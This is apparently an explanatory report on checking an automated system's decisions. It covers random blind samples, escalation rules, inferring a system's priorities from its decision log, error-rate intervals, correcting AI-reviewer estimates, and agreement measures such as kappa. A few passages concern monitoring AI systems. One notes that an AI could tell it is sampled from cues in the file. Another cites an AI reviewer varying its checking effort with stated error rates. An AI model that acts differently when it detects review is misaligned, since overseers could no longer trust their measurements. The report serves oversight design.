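# Monitoring AI decisions: random cross-checks, escalation, and comparing a system's observed priorities with the intended ones

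## The four checks and the terms needed to describe them

Monitoring AI decisions means checking an automated system's decisions on individual cases, such as benefit claims, loan applications or social network posts, when there are too many for people to review them all. Organisations can have someone judge a random sample afresh, look at where reviewers disagree, pass disputed or important cases to someone with more time or authority, and study past decisions to find out what the system tends to prioritise.

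For example, a public programme that pays for home repairs might use an AI system to decide 10,000 applications a month, based on how badly the household needs help, how urgent the repair is and what it costs. Of these, 200 are large cases involving big sums, and 9,800 are ordinary ones, such as a boiler, a leaking gutter or a broken lock. If a caseworker needs twenty minutes to read a file and judge it properly, reviewing all 10,000 would take more than 3,300 hours a month. That is full-time work for about 22 people, who would be doing the job the programme bought the system to do.

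Other systems make so many decisions that checking every one a second time is impossible. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (December 2022) examines a program that gives some users' posts extra review before Facebook or Instagram removes them. Meta, which owns both platforms, had told the Board that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day. The Board pointed out that 99% accuracy would still leave one million mistakes a day. Reviewing every attempt a second time, at thirty seconds each, would require more than 100,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

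A small review team with a large caseload may miss problems because it never opens many of the files, even if it judges well the ones it does open. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) reports a simulation in which AI agents handed out scarce resources and a separate agent audited them. When the researchers capped the auditor at one review per turn, the share of cases it reviewed fell from 100% to 65.6%. Among the cases it did review, it caught bias about as often as before (85.7% against 81.6%, a difference well within chance). How an organisation picks cases for review therefore matters a good deal.

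### The vocabulary

Suppose a tenant asks for a new boiler in January and the system refuses. The *criteria* are the written rules or standards that ought to settle the case. Here they might include a page on what counts as need and a clause that puts winter heating failures in the most urgent class. A *reviewer* is a person or an AI model that judges a case the system has already decided. In a *blind second review*, the reviewer sees neither the first decision nor any other reviewer's judgment. This matters because someone who knows that the system refused the boiler may look for reasons to refuse it too, and agreement between the two would then prove little. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) went further in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, which compared human and AI coders of political texts. Their three human coders did not discuss difficult cases at all, because discussion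 could have given them a shared reading that the written rules did not contain.

*Escalation* means passing a case to another reviewer with more time, skill or authority. The *overturn rate* is the share of reviewed decisions that the review changes. If caseworkers re-examine the 200 large cases and change ten decisions, the overturn rate is 5%. That figure can't be assumed to hold for the 9,800 ordinary cases, where errors may be more or less common. Not every change is a correction, since the second judgment can be the wrong one.

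The *decision log* is the stored record of each case, the options available, the decision and its circumstances. It is easy to leave out the options, but they are hard to reconstruct later. If an entry reads only "boiler refused, 14 January", nobody can work out from it what the system funded instead.

### Errors, disagreements and contested cases

When a reviewer would have paid for the boiler and the system refused, one of them may have made a mistake, or the criteria may not settle the case. An *error* is a wrong decision in a case that the criteria do settle, whether or not anyone notices it. For example, the system makes an error if it marks a repair as routine when the clause puts winter heating failures in the top class and the file shows a dead boiler in January. A *disagreement* means only that two reviewers, or a reviewer and the system, gave different answers. A *contested case*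 is one that the criteria do not settle. Suppose the rules cover "essential repairs" and the tenant wants a stairlift mended, though she can still get upstairs with a neighbour's help. Two careful people can read the same rule and the same file and reach opposite decisions.

Whether two reviewers agree is an imperfect guide to whether a case is contested or whether their decision is correct. They can agree on a contested case out of shared habit, or make the same error because neither knows the relevant clause. They can also disagree about a case that the rules settle, because one of them was tired.

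Nakamura and colleagues make the same point about AI models that label texts: when a model's label differs from a human's, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or both readings may be defensible. Their data suggest that the last possibility should be taken seriously. They had 13 models and three people apply identical instructions to texts from 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the people agreed most, the models matched a given person at a rate of about 0.89 on texts where the other two people agreed with each other, and about 0.66 where those two disagreed. Models and people thus tend to have trouble with the same texts, although readers can disagree about a text because it is hard as well as because the instructions allow more than one reading.

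In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) offer a usable procedure for telling the possibilities apart. They work with codebooks, the written instructions researchers use to sort texts into categories, and start from cases where a model's answer differs from the reference answer. The reviewer first asks whether the written rules are clear enough to decide the case. If the rules clearly support the reference answer, the model has made an error. If they clearly support the model's answer, or if near-identical cases have different reference answers, the reference answers are at fault. If the rules are incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent, but better wording of the existing concept would fix them, the codebook is at fault. If only a new substantive criterion would decide the case, whoever has authority over the concept is responsible for setting it. This report calls cases of the last two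 kinds contested cases.

One of their codebooks is for classifying reports of political violence in Pakistan. Its definition of assassination requires deliberate targeting, but a clarification applies the label whenever a body is found with bullet wounds or marks of torture. Readers who follow the definition will classify an unexplained killing differently from those who follow the clarification, and the codebook supports both readings.

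Written rules can also leave out more than their writers realise. Tai and Li cite a codebook on which the original, trained team reached an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Outsiders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The codebook had apparently left out much of what the original team knew.

Some disagreements arise because annotators misunderstand the task. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes annotators who judged an entire conversation when they were supposed to judge only the AI model's response. Clearer task instructions would fix that, but not the other disagreements in the study, which arose because the policy didn't specify whether deflecting a harmful request is good enough.

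### What each check can find

A *random cross-check* is a blind second review of cases drawn by chance, each with a known probability of selection. Because those probabilities are known, the sample can be used to estimate how often the system is wrong across all 10,000 decisions. Meta does something similar. According to *Precision*, a page on Meta's methods, staff relabel samples of the content that the company has acted against, sometimes with two people per item and a third to break ties. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the share of correct actions at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. This figure excludes posts that broke the rules and stayed up, just as a sample of refused grants would reveal nothing about grants wrongly paid. Random samples are poor at finding rare faults. In an example from Jarmak's *Engineering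 Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 20 of every 1,000 items have clear defects, so a random sample of 100 will contain about two. Random samples can also miss brief faults. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mention a bug that more than doubled wrongful removals for a very short time in late 2025, and a small sample spread over the whole quarter could easily have caught few of them.

If reviewers keep differing over the same kind of application, the criteria may be too unclear for them to reach the same answer, so it makes sense to collect and read their disagreements. The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same answer. A stricter measure, kappa, corrects for agreement by chance. Neither can reveal *shared errors*, the mistakes that several reviewers make on the same cases. Jarmak imagines two graders that pass everything put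 in front of them. They agree on 100% of items, but neither has shown any ability to recognise a defect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 AI models judge true and false claims. They found that pairs of models both accepted about 13% of the false claims, even after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, and a check triggered by disagreement would not have flagged any of these.

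Escalation rules pick out decisions that the system should not make alone, either because reviewers dispute them or because they are *high-impact cases*, in which a wrong decision would do large or irreversible harm. If the grant programme escalates only its 200 large cases, its *automation rate*, the share of cases the system decides without escalation, is 98%. Meta describes a rule of this sort in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), under which AI takes on more enforcement while people keep, among other things, the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Someone has to write an impact rule in advance, and it will cover only the harms that person thought of. For example, the programme treats a frayed cable as an ordinary case because it costs little to replace, but the cable can burn the house down. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) looked back at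 15 incidents in a personal-assistant system with 827 automated governance checks, and found that the checks had prevented none of them beforehand, though they later blocked repeats in 87% of cases. Wu studied only incidents that had got past the automated monitoring, which partly explains why none were prevented, and the result comes from one small system, but a check is still plainly easier to get right after a failure than before it.

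Reviewers can check many cases in these ways without learning what the system weighs most heavily. To learn that, they have to infer the system's priorities from the choices in its decision log (its revealed preferences) and compare them with the *intended priorities*, the order or weights that those responsible want the system to apply. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) takes the first step for medical triage, combining a model's probability estimates with its referral decisions to infer how much worse it treats a missed emergency than a needless referral. The result covers many decisions together. Similarly, the grant system's log might show that it rejects too many urgent repairs without showing which household should have received the money. Finding the individual decisions that went wrong requires a separate test. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated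 Hiring* (2026) reports on a method that scored each hiring decision for bias. The highest-ranked 5% of decisions contained 55% of all harmed candidates, while a random 5% contained 6%.

### A fault that no single decision shows

Suppose the money left one afternoon will pay for either one urgent repair, a failing roof beam, or four cheap ones: a gate, a gutter, a cracked pane and a sticking door. The system funds the four and puts off the beam until next month. The criteria include cost as well as need and urgency, and four households benefit instead of one, so a reviewer who opens any of the five files will find a decent reason for the decision. By the end of the month, the system has made every similar choice the same way, and no urgent repair that had to compete with cheaper ones has received any money.

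Reviewing these decisions case by case reveals no problem. A random cross-check samples some of them, the reviewers find each one defensible, and the estimated error rate stays close to zero. None of the repairs is among the 200 large cases, so no impact rule applies. A blind reviewer may occasionally prefer the beam, but the criteria allow either answer, so the programme records the difference as a contested case. The reviewer would favour the beam in every such disagreement, but seeing that pattern requires comparing the cases with each other.

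Whether the pattern is a fault depends on what the programme's managers wanted. If they wanted to help as many households as possible with each month's money, the system has done that. If they wanted urgent repairs to come first, it has acted against that aim every afternoon, although it never broke a written rule.

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in experiments. The researchers gave AI agents invented personas that differed in race, gender identity or political ideology, and had them choose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations. In one scenario, only 25% of the "very conservative" personas completed the census online, while every persona in the four other ideological groups did. There is nothing wrong with filling in a census form offline, so no single choice would have given a reviewer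 reason to object. The researchers collected 506 scenarios with a statistically significant split between groups. However, they were searching for such splits and rewrote scenarios that failed to produce one, so the collection shows that the effect occurs across many kinds of decision but not how common it is.

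## What a random sample of decisions can and cannot show

To find out how common a fault is, an organisation needs a random sample of decisions. A few hundred of the month's 10,000 are enough for a rough estimate, because a wrong decision that no one noticed is as likely to be drawn as one that led to a complaint. This holds only if the sample is properly random, and most of the mistakes that bias a sample are mundane.

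### Drawing the sample

A draw needs a complete list of the decisions that the estimate will cover, which statisticians call the population. For the grant programme, this is everything the system decided between the first and the last day of the month, including refusals and any applications it closed without a full assessment. Gaps in the list are easy to overlook. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on US veterans' disputes over benefits, publishes an accuracy rate that it calculates from a random sample. GAO's *Board of Veterans’ Appeals Has Made Improvements in Quality Assurance* (2005) describes two old faults in that rate: the sample had missed decisions from late in the fiscal year, and the formula did not weight the results properly. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

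The draw should come after the system has decided, so that the selection can't affect the decision. It should also be unpredictable. Taking every 33rd application would give about 300 ordinary cases spread evenly over the month, but anyone who knew the rule could work out which applications would be checked. A random number generator avoids this if the programme runs it once the decisions are final. The programme should also store the starting number so that an auditor can repeat the draw. To avoid waiting until the end of the month, the programme can draw every night from that day's decisions, using the same probability each time. It shouldn't stop on reaching 300 cases, because then nobody would check the last few days.

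The programme records each case's probability of selection. If it draws 300 of its 9,800 ordinary cases, the probability is 300/9,800, or about 3.1%, and each sampled case represents about 32.7 cases. The probabilities don't have to be equal as long as the programme knows them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views went to content that broke its rules. A post has a higher chance of selection if many people saw it or if a safety model gave it a high risk score. In the estimate, each sampled post is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so drawing more of the risky posts doesn't inflate the result. Even posts with the lowest scores keep some chance of selection, because reweighting can't correct for posts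 that could never be drawn.

Reviewers then judge the sampled cases blind. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a careful audit of 400 pairs of test cases, drawn at random from 6,913. Each pair showed a case before and after a change to one piece of evidence. Three reviewers examined every pair independently before discussing any disagreements. They could not see the expected result or the AI models' judgments, and they learned the purpose of the change only after giving a first judgment. But they took the labels on the original cases as correct, so the audit could not have found mistakes in those labels.

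Reviewers also have to finish every case in the sample. Files with missing documents take the longest to review and may well be the ones the system got wrong. Swapping them for easier files would make the error rate look too low.

In a simple random sample, every case has the same probability of selection. Such a sample of 500 from all 10,000 applications would contain only about ten of the 200 large ones, too few to judge how well the system handles them. A stratified sample avoids this by dividing the population into groups, or strata, and sampling each at its own rate. The grant programme reviews all 200 large cases, because mistakes in them cost so much, and draws 300 of the 9,800 ordinary ones. At twenty minutes a file, the 500 reviews take about 167 hours, slightly more than one full-time job.

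Other organisations stratify by where they expect trouble. Meta's *Prevalence*, a page on how the company estimates what its users see, gives the example of sampling views in Groups at a higher rate than views in Feed if violations are more common in Groups. Recidiviz, a nonprofit that makes software for prison and probation staff, stratifies by the verdict of an AI reviewer. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) explains that people there read every AI-written note the reviewer marks as faulty, plus a sample of those it marks as good. Without that sample, they would not find the faults the AI reviewer misses.

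### From the sample to an error rate

Suppose reviewers find 12 errors in the 300 ordinary cases, and assume for now that they are right about all of them. The estimated error rate is 12/300, or 4%. Another 300 cases would have given a slightly different number, so the estimate needs an interval around it. A common choice for small percentages is the Wilson interval. For a share p in a sample of n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from the lower to the upper value of

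(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.04 and n = 300, the interval is 2.3% to 6.9%, or about 226 to 672 wrong decisions among the 9,800 ordinary cases. If the programme repeated the exercise every month, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for their month.

The width of the interval depends on the number of cases sampled and hardly at all on the size of the population. A sample of 300 would be about as informative if the programme handled ten times as many applications. Halving the width takes four times as many reviews. With 1,200 cases and the same 4%, the interval would still run from about 3.0% to 5.3%, and the reviews would take 400 hours instead of 100.

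The Board of Veterans' Appeals samples about 300 draft decisions a month, split between two appeals systems, according to GAO's *Board of Veterans' Appeals Should Address Gaps in Its Quality Assurance Process* (2023). In the newer system, reviewers found errors in 144 (8.1%) of the 1,779 drafts sampled in fiscal year 2022. GAO applied that rate to all 23,529 decisions and estimated that 1,620 to 2,220 of them contained errors. The true number may be lower, because judges could correct a draft before it went out.

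A system can make errors even when a random sample of its decisions contains none. If the true error rate is p, the chance that 300 sampled cases are all correct is (1 − p) to the power of 300. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so a clean sample of 300 rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 1%. The *rule of three* approximates this limit by dividing three by the sample size. For the grant programme, a clean sample would still be compatible with 98 wrong decisions among the ordinary cases.

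Meta has the same problem with violations that few people see. When its samples contain too few for a precise estimate, it publishes only an upper limit, and it gives the example of 0.04% of views for terrorist propaganda. By the rule of three, supporting that limit would require a sample of 7,500 views with no violations.

A random sample can easily miss small faults. Suppose the system mishandles ten ordinary applications in a month, all reports of frayed cables. Each has a 96.9% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that at least one is included is 1 − 0.969¹⁰, or about 27%. To raise that to 95%, the programme would have to review roughly 2,500 ordinary cases a month. If the fault persists for a year, the chance that at least one such case appears in the monthly samples is about 98%. But reviewers who find a single mishandled cable report among a dozen assorted errors have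 little reason to suspect a pattern. If the programme already has doubts about electrical repairs, it does better to sample them heavily as a separate stratum.

To estimate the number of wrong decisions among all 10,000, the programme counts each error it has found as 1 divided by that case's probability of selection, then adds up the results. Suppose the review of the 200 large cases finds ten errors. Their probability of selection was 1, so they count as ten. The 12 errors in the ordinary cases count as 32.7 each, or 392 in total. The estimate is therefore 402 wrong decisions, or about 4.0%. Pooling the two groups without weights would give 22 errors in 500 cases, or 4.4%. The two figures are close only because the groups have similar error rates. With 40 errors among the large cases instead of ten, the pooled figure would be 10.4%, while the weighted one would be 4.3%.

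Unequal sampling probabilities make the estimate of the overall error rate less precise. Dobi and colleagues measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the grant programme this is about 312, so its 500 reviews estimate the overall error rate about as precisely as a simple random sample of 312 cases would. The programme accepts this loss in order to check every large case.

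### Reviewers who make mistakes

All these figures assume that the reviewers' judgments are correct. Suppose the programme also has an AI reviewer check all 9,800 ordinary cases, and it flags 6% of them as wrong. Checking every case removes the sampling error but not the reviewer's own mistakes. Its *sensitivity*, the share of wrong decisions that it flags, is 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of right decisions that it passes, is 97%.

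The Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests, turns the flag rate into an estimate of the true error rate:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is 0.03/0.77, or about 3.9%. In 1,000 cases, that means 39 wrong decisions, of which the reviewer flags 31 and misses eight. The reviewer also flags 3% of the 961 right decisions, which adds 29 false alarms, nearly half of the 60 total flags.

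When errors are rare, specificity matters more than sensitivity, because false alarms come from the correct decisions, which far outnumber the errors. In Dobi and colleagues' extreme case, one item in a thousand breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, so about half the items it flags break no rule. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate internally and applies the correction once the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the grant example, the false-alarm rate is half the measured rate.

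The corrected figure is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of specificity. Suppose the programme tests the AI reviewer on 100 decisions known to be right, and the reviewer passes 97. The true specificity could then be from about 92% to 99%. The formula gives an error rate of 6.3% if specificity is 99%, zero if it is 94%, and a negative number if it is 92%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides an interval that includes this uncertainty. It also gives a rule for dividing a limited number of test cases between right and wrong decisions. With the grant programme's figures, that means testing about six right decisions for every wrong one. In the paper's simulations, intervals calculated from an AI judge's raw scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

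The formula also requires the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the test as in the real work. Lee and colleagues consider this realistic when the same model uses the same instructions throughout. If they are right, a programme can test its reviewer once and keep using the result even when the error rate changes, but there are at least two reasons to doubt this assumption.

A reviewer may check harder when it expects more errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts containing twelve figures that another AI had taken from company statements. Its instructions gave the error rate and counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. The reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose. At 5%, where checking every line and checking none came to nearly the same total time, it checked every line 54% of the time. It caught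 every planted error in the lines it checked, so its sensitivity depended on how many lines it chose to check. If a programme tells its reviewer to expect many errors during the test and few afterwards, the sensitivity measured in the test will be wrong for correcting later results.

A reviewer may also judge one system's work more accurately than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well AI judges could tell right from wrong answers by two models, using sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.18 on the first model's answers and 0.53 on the second's. Applying the same correction to both models could make the worse one appear better, with a narrow uncertainty interval around the wrong result. A grant programme whose supplier replaces the decision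 system in March should therefore not use a January test of the reviewer to correct April's figures.

### Combining AI and human judgments

A programme that has people review 300 cases at random every month doesn't need to rely on an old test. It can use those same cases to correct the AI reviewer. This is the idea of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023:

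estimated error rate = AI flag rate on all cases − average of (AI judgment − human judgment) in the sample

Each judgment counts as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Suppose the AI reviewer flags 19 of the 300 sampled cases, including 10 of the 12 errors and 9 decisions that were right. It has flagged seven more cases than there were errors, or 2.3% of the sample. Subtracting this from its 6% flag rate gives an estimated error rate of 3.7%.

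The gain in precision is small because the AI reviewer made 11 mistakes in the sample (two misses and nine false alarms), almost as many as the 12 errors it was looking for. Correcting for these mistakes adds nearly as much uncertainty as the AI's judgments on the other cases remove. A refinement called power tuning gives the AI judgments less weight when they are less informative. It starts from the human figure and adds a fraction of the difference between the AI's flag rate on all cases and its flag rate in the sample. With the numbers above, the best fraction is about one half, and the estimate is 4.0% + 0.5 × (6.0% − 6.3%), or 3.8%.

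| Method, using the same 300 human reviews | Estimated error rate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments alone | 4.0% | ± 2.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, with the reviewer tested on the 300 cases | 3.6% | ± 2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.7% | ± 2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with power tuning | 3.8% | ± 1.7 points |

With power tuning, the AI reviewer improves precision as much as about 200 extra human reviews would. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate from the human judgments alone, because the sample contains only 12 errors for estimating the reviewer's sensitivity and too few correct decisions to estimate its specificity precisely.

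Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found the same ranking of methods on real data. They had two AI judges choose between pairs of chatbot answers for which people had already recorded a preference. They then hid 90% of the human choices, leaving 40 to 50 for each comparison, and tried to recover the overall human preference. The intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with power tuning, compared with 35 to 44 for the basic version and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. The raw AI scores did worst, and for some comparisons their intervals never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits of the data.

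Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference, unlike Rogan-Gladen, goes wrong if errors are more or less common in the human-reviewed cases than in the rest. They are right about the mathematics, and the objection matters to anyone who reuses an old set of reviewed cases. It matters much less for a fresh random sample from the same month, in which errors should be about as common as in the other cases. Their results also give reason not to rely too much on AI reviewers. On a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots, none of the seven AI judges they examined was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the same number of human labels alone, though one judge was accurate enough on another benchmark.

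The method also needs enough human reviews. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package that does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, because the method does poorly with very few. In the paper's roughly 3.7 million simulated trials of nine statistical tests, false alarms stayed at the intended rate even with several kinds of bias combined. But 15 labels are far too few for rare errors. At a 4% error rate, a random 15 grant cases would probably contain no errors, so they would not show what the AI reviewer misses.

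Prediction-powered inference needs more adaptation for some measures than for a plain error rate. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends it to search results, where people label single documents but the score is calculated for the whole list. The paper tests the extension on a public benchmark and in a live product experiment.

### Measuring errors and reducing them

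Reviewing 300 ordinary cases turns up 12 errors, which the programme can correct. At that rate, about 380 other ordinary applicants have also had a wrong decision, and nobody knows who they are. Reviewing a random sample is a good way to measure a problem, but it fixes very little of it unless someone uses the results to change how the system decides.

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice used random samples only to measure how consistently it reviews papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the experiment that Cortes and Lawrence ran as programme chairs in 2014. They chose 170 of 1,678 submitted papers at random and had two separate committees review each one. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%. Each committee rejected about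 half of the papers that the other accepted.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. They duplicated 10% of the papers without telling the committees that there was an experiment. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

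The Wilson interval is 19.8% to 33.1% for the 2014 figure and 20.4% to 25.9% for the 2021 figure, so the two experiments don't show that decisions became more or less consistent, even though the 2014 result had caused a good deal of public discussion.

Neither experiment could show which committee was right, and two committees that agreed could both have chosen badly. Cortes and Lawrence found that among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations, though citations are a rough guide to quality.

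The Board of Veterans' Appeals wanted its sample both to measure errors and to reduce them. From 1998, it had a team of staff lawyers review randomly selected drafts of its judges' decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before it went out. The random selection also made the programme an experiment. Any later difference between reviewed and unreviewed cases, beyond what chance would produce, had to come from the review.

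*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016, when the Board selected 5–10% of drafts for review. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often those appeals overturned the Board's decisions. The sample was large enough for precise estimates, so any effect of practical importance would probably have shown up.

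They attributed the failure to the programme's other purpose, which was to produce the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress. The fewer errors the reviewers recorded, the better that rate looked. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), the Board claimed an accuracy of 91–95% for over a decade. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, the case came back to the Board nearly three-quarters of the time. This suggests that the reviewers' idea of an error was much narrower than the court's. It doesn't mean that three-quarters of all the decisions were wrong, because veterans are more likely to appeal the weak ones.

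*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress and other overseers. David Ames had run the Board's quality review office, so he knew the programme from the inside but was hardly neutral.

GAO's 2023 audit supports much of their account. The Board's reviewers recorded only errors they considered "undebatable", and a majority of the team had to agree on each one. Judges were free to ignore the memos, and the Board didn't track whether judges corrected anything. It had also lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined. GAO recommended that the Board write down how it calculates the accuracy rate and analyse what causes its most common errors, and later still listed these recommendations as open.

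An AI system may be easier to improve than a panel of judges, since one correction to its instructions can apply to every later case, but someone still has to make that correction. At Recidiviz, the results of human review have fixed consequences. As Inagaki describes it, when a new product for recording meetings is introduced, people check every output and use is limited to 20 meetings a week. If serious and moderate errors stay below set thresholds, the product moves to 10% human review, and later to a smaller sample with no limit on volume. The thresholds become stricter at each stage, and a sustained rise in errors returns the product to the previous one. Inagaki gives no results, so it isn't clear how well this works, but the Board's programme had no comparable procedure.

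### Whether the prospect of review changes behaviour

People who know that someone may check their work might take more care over all of it. The veterans' study can't show whether the judges did, because every draft had a chance of selection and the judges wrote their drafts before the draw. Any extra care would have gone into reviewed and unreviewed cases alike, so comparing the two shows the effect of the reviewers' corrections but not any deterrent effect. To measure deterrence, the Board would have had to exempt some judges from review, or give judges different chances of selection and tell them what those chances were.

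There is better evidence on what happens when people know they are already in the sample. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, this knowledge made the sample less typical of the conference as a whole. Researchers whose papers had been duplicated learned about it just before they received their reviews, because they had to answer two sets. The organisers asked them to treat the sets independently, but some put much more work into the copy that seemed likelier to succeed, and in 50 cases they replied only to the one with the higher score. Committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated copies, against 25.8% of the papers outside the experiment, and Beygelzimer and colleagues think the researchers' behaviour may explain the difference. Researchers with duplicated papers were also less likely than others to withdraw after seeing their reviews, presumably because they had two chances of acceptance.

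An AI system can't respond to a draw that happens after it has decided, unless something in the file, such as a test account, an extra field or an unusual time of day, reveals the selection. Sampled cases should therefore reach the system in exactly the same form as the rest. But a general warning that someone may review its decisions can influence every case. *Counting the Bandages* makes such an influence plausible, because the AI reviewer there adjusted its effort to the error rate and costs in its instructions. However, that model was checking another system's work, and the experiment didn't vary the chance that its own mistakes would be caught. The grant programme could test the effect directly by adding the warning to a random half of its applications for a month. Reviewers who don't know which applications included the warning would then judge a sample from each half.

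## What it means when reviewers agree

Suppose two caseworkers judge the same 100 applications without seeing each other's answers, and agree on 95 of them. The programme's managers can't conclude from the agreement rate alone that the two apply the criteria in the same way, or that the 95 shared answers are right.

### Measuring agreement

For example, reviewers A and B judge 100 boiler repairs and 100 fence repairs. Boiler repairs nearly always meet the criteria in January, but about half of the fence repairs don't.

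| | Boilers | Fences |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 95 | 45 |
| Both refuse | 0 | 50 |
| Only A refuses | 3 | 3 |
| Only B refuses | 2 | 2 |

The agreement rate, or share of matching answers, is 95% for boilers and for fences. But two reviewers who approved nearly every boiler without opening the file would also agree nearly every time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

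kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement rate. Pe is the agreement rate we would expect if each reviewer approved the same share of cases but picked them at random. A approves 97% of the boilers and B 98%, so by chance they would both approve 0.97 × 0.98 = 95.06% and both refuse 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.06%. Pe is therefore 95.12%, slightly higher than Po, and kappa is about −0.02. For fences, A approves 47% and B 48%, so Pe is 0.47 × 0.48 + 0.53 × 0.52 = 50.12%, and kappa is 0.90.

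Cohen's kappa works only for two reviewers. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups by counting pairs. If n reviewers judge case i, and nᵢⱼ of them give answer j, the agreement on that case is

Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If two of three reviewers approve, only one of the three pairs agrees, so Pᵢ is 1/3. Po is the average of Pᵢ over all cases, and Pe is the sum of the squares of each answer's overall share. The formula for kappa is the same as Cohen's.

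Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of reviewers for every case. A programme that brings in a third person only to break ties doesn't have that, and it can use Krippendorff's alpha instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha in terms of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Here Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can be calculated when some judgments are missing, and it can weight some disagreements more heavily than others. If reviewers rate urgency from 1 to 5, for example, 1 against 5 can count much more than 4 against 5. With two reviewers and yes-or-no answers, alpha is 1 − (n − 1)d / (n₀n₁), where n is the total number of judgments, d is the number of disagreements, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of refusals and approvals. For the boilers, alpha is 1 − (199 × 5)/(5 × 195), or −0.02.

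| Measure | When it applies | Boilers | Fences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Two reviewers | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two reviewers judge every case | −0.02 | 0.90 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several reviewers, the same number for each case | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of reviewers, missing judgments, graded answers | −0.02 | 0.90 |

### When one answer is rare

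Kappa differs so much between the two batches because A and B refused five boiler applications between them but never the same one, whereas they both refused 50 of the 55 fence applications that at least one of them refused. Only the fence result is reassuring about whether the programme's reviewers can recognise an application that fails the criteria.

The boiler result isn't damning either, because there were only five refusals. If A and B had both refused one of the boilers they both approved, kappa would have been 0.26. If they had both refused two, it would have been 0.42. The agreement rate would still have been 95% in both cases.

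University instructors produced much the same pattern when they graded students' work. In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), two instructors separately graded 55 draft research proposals on 36 criteria and 110 student reviews on 24. For the criteria that award extra points to reviews, agreement was 0.98, counting near misses as partial agreement, and alpha was −0.01. Zyska and colleagues trust the agreement figure more than alpha because, on some criteria, one grade covered over 90% of cases. That is reasonable for those criteria, but the instructors also differed a good deal over the proposals' methodology, where agreement was 0.62 and alpha 0.18.

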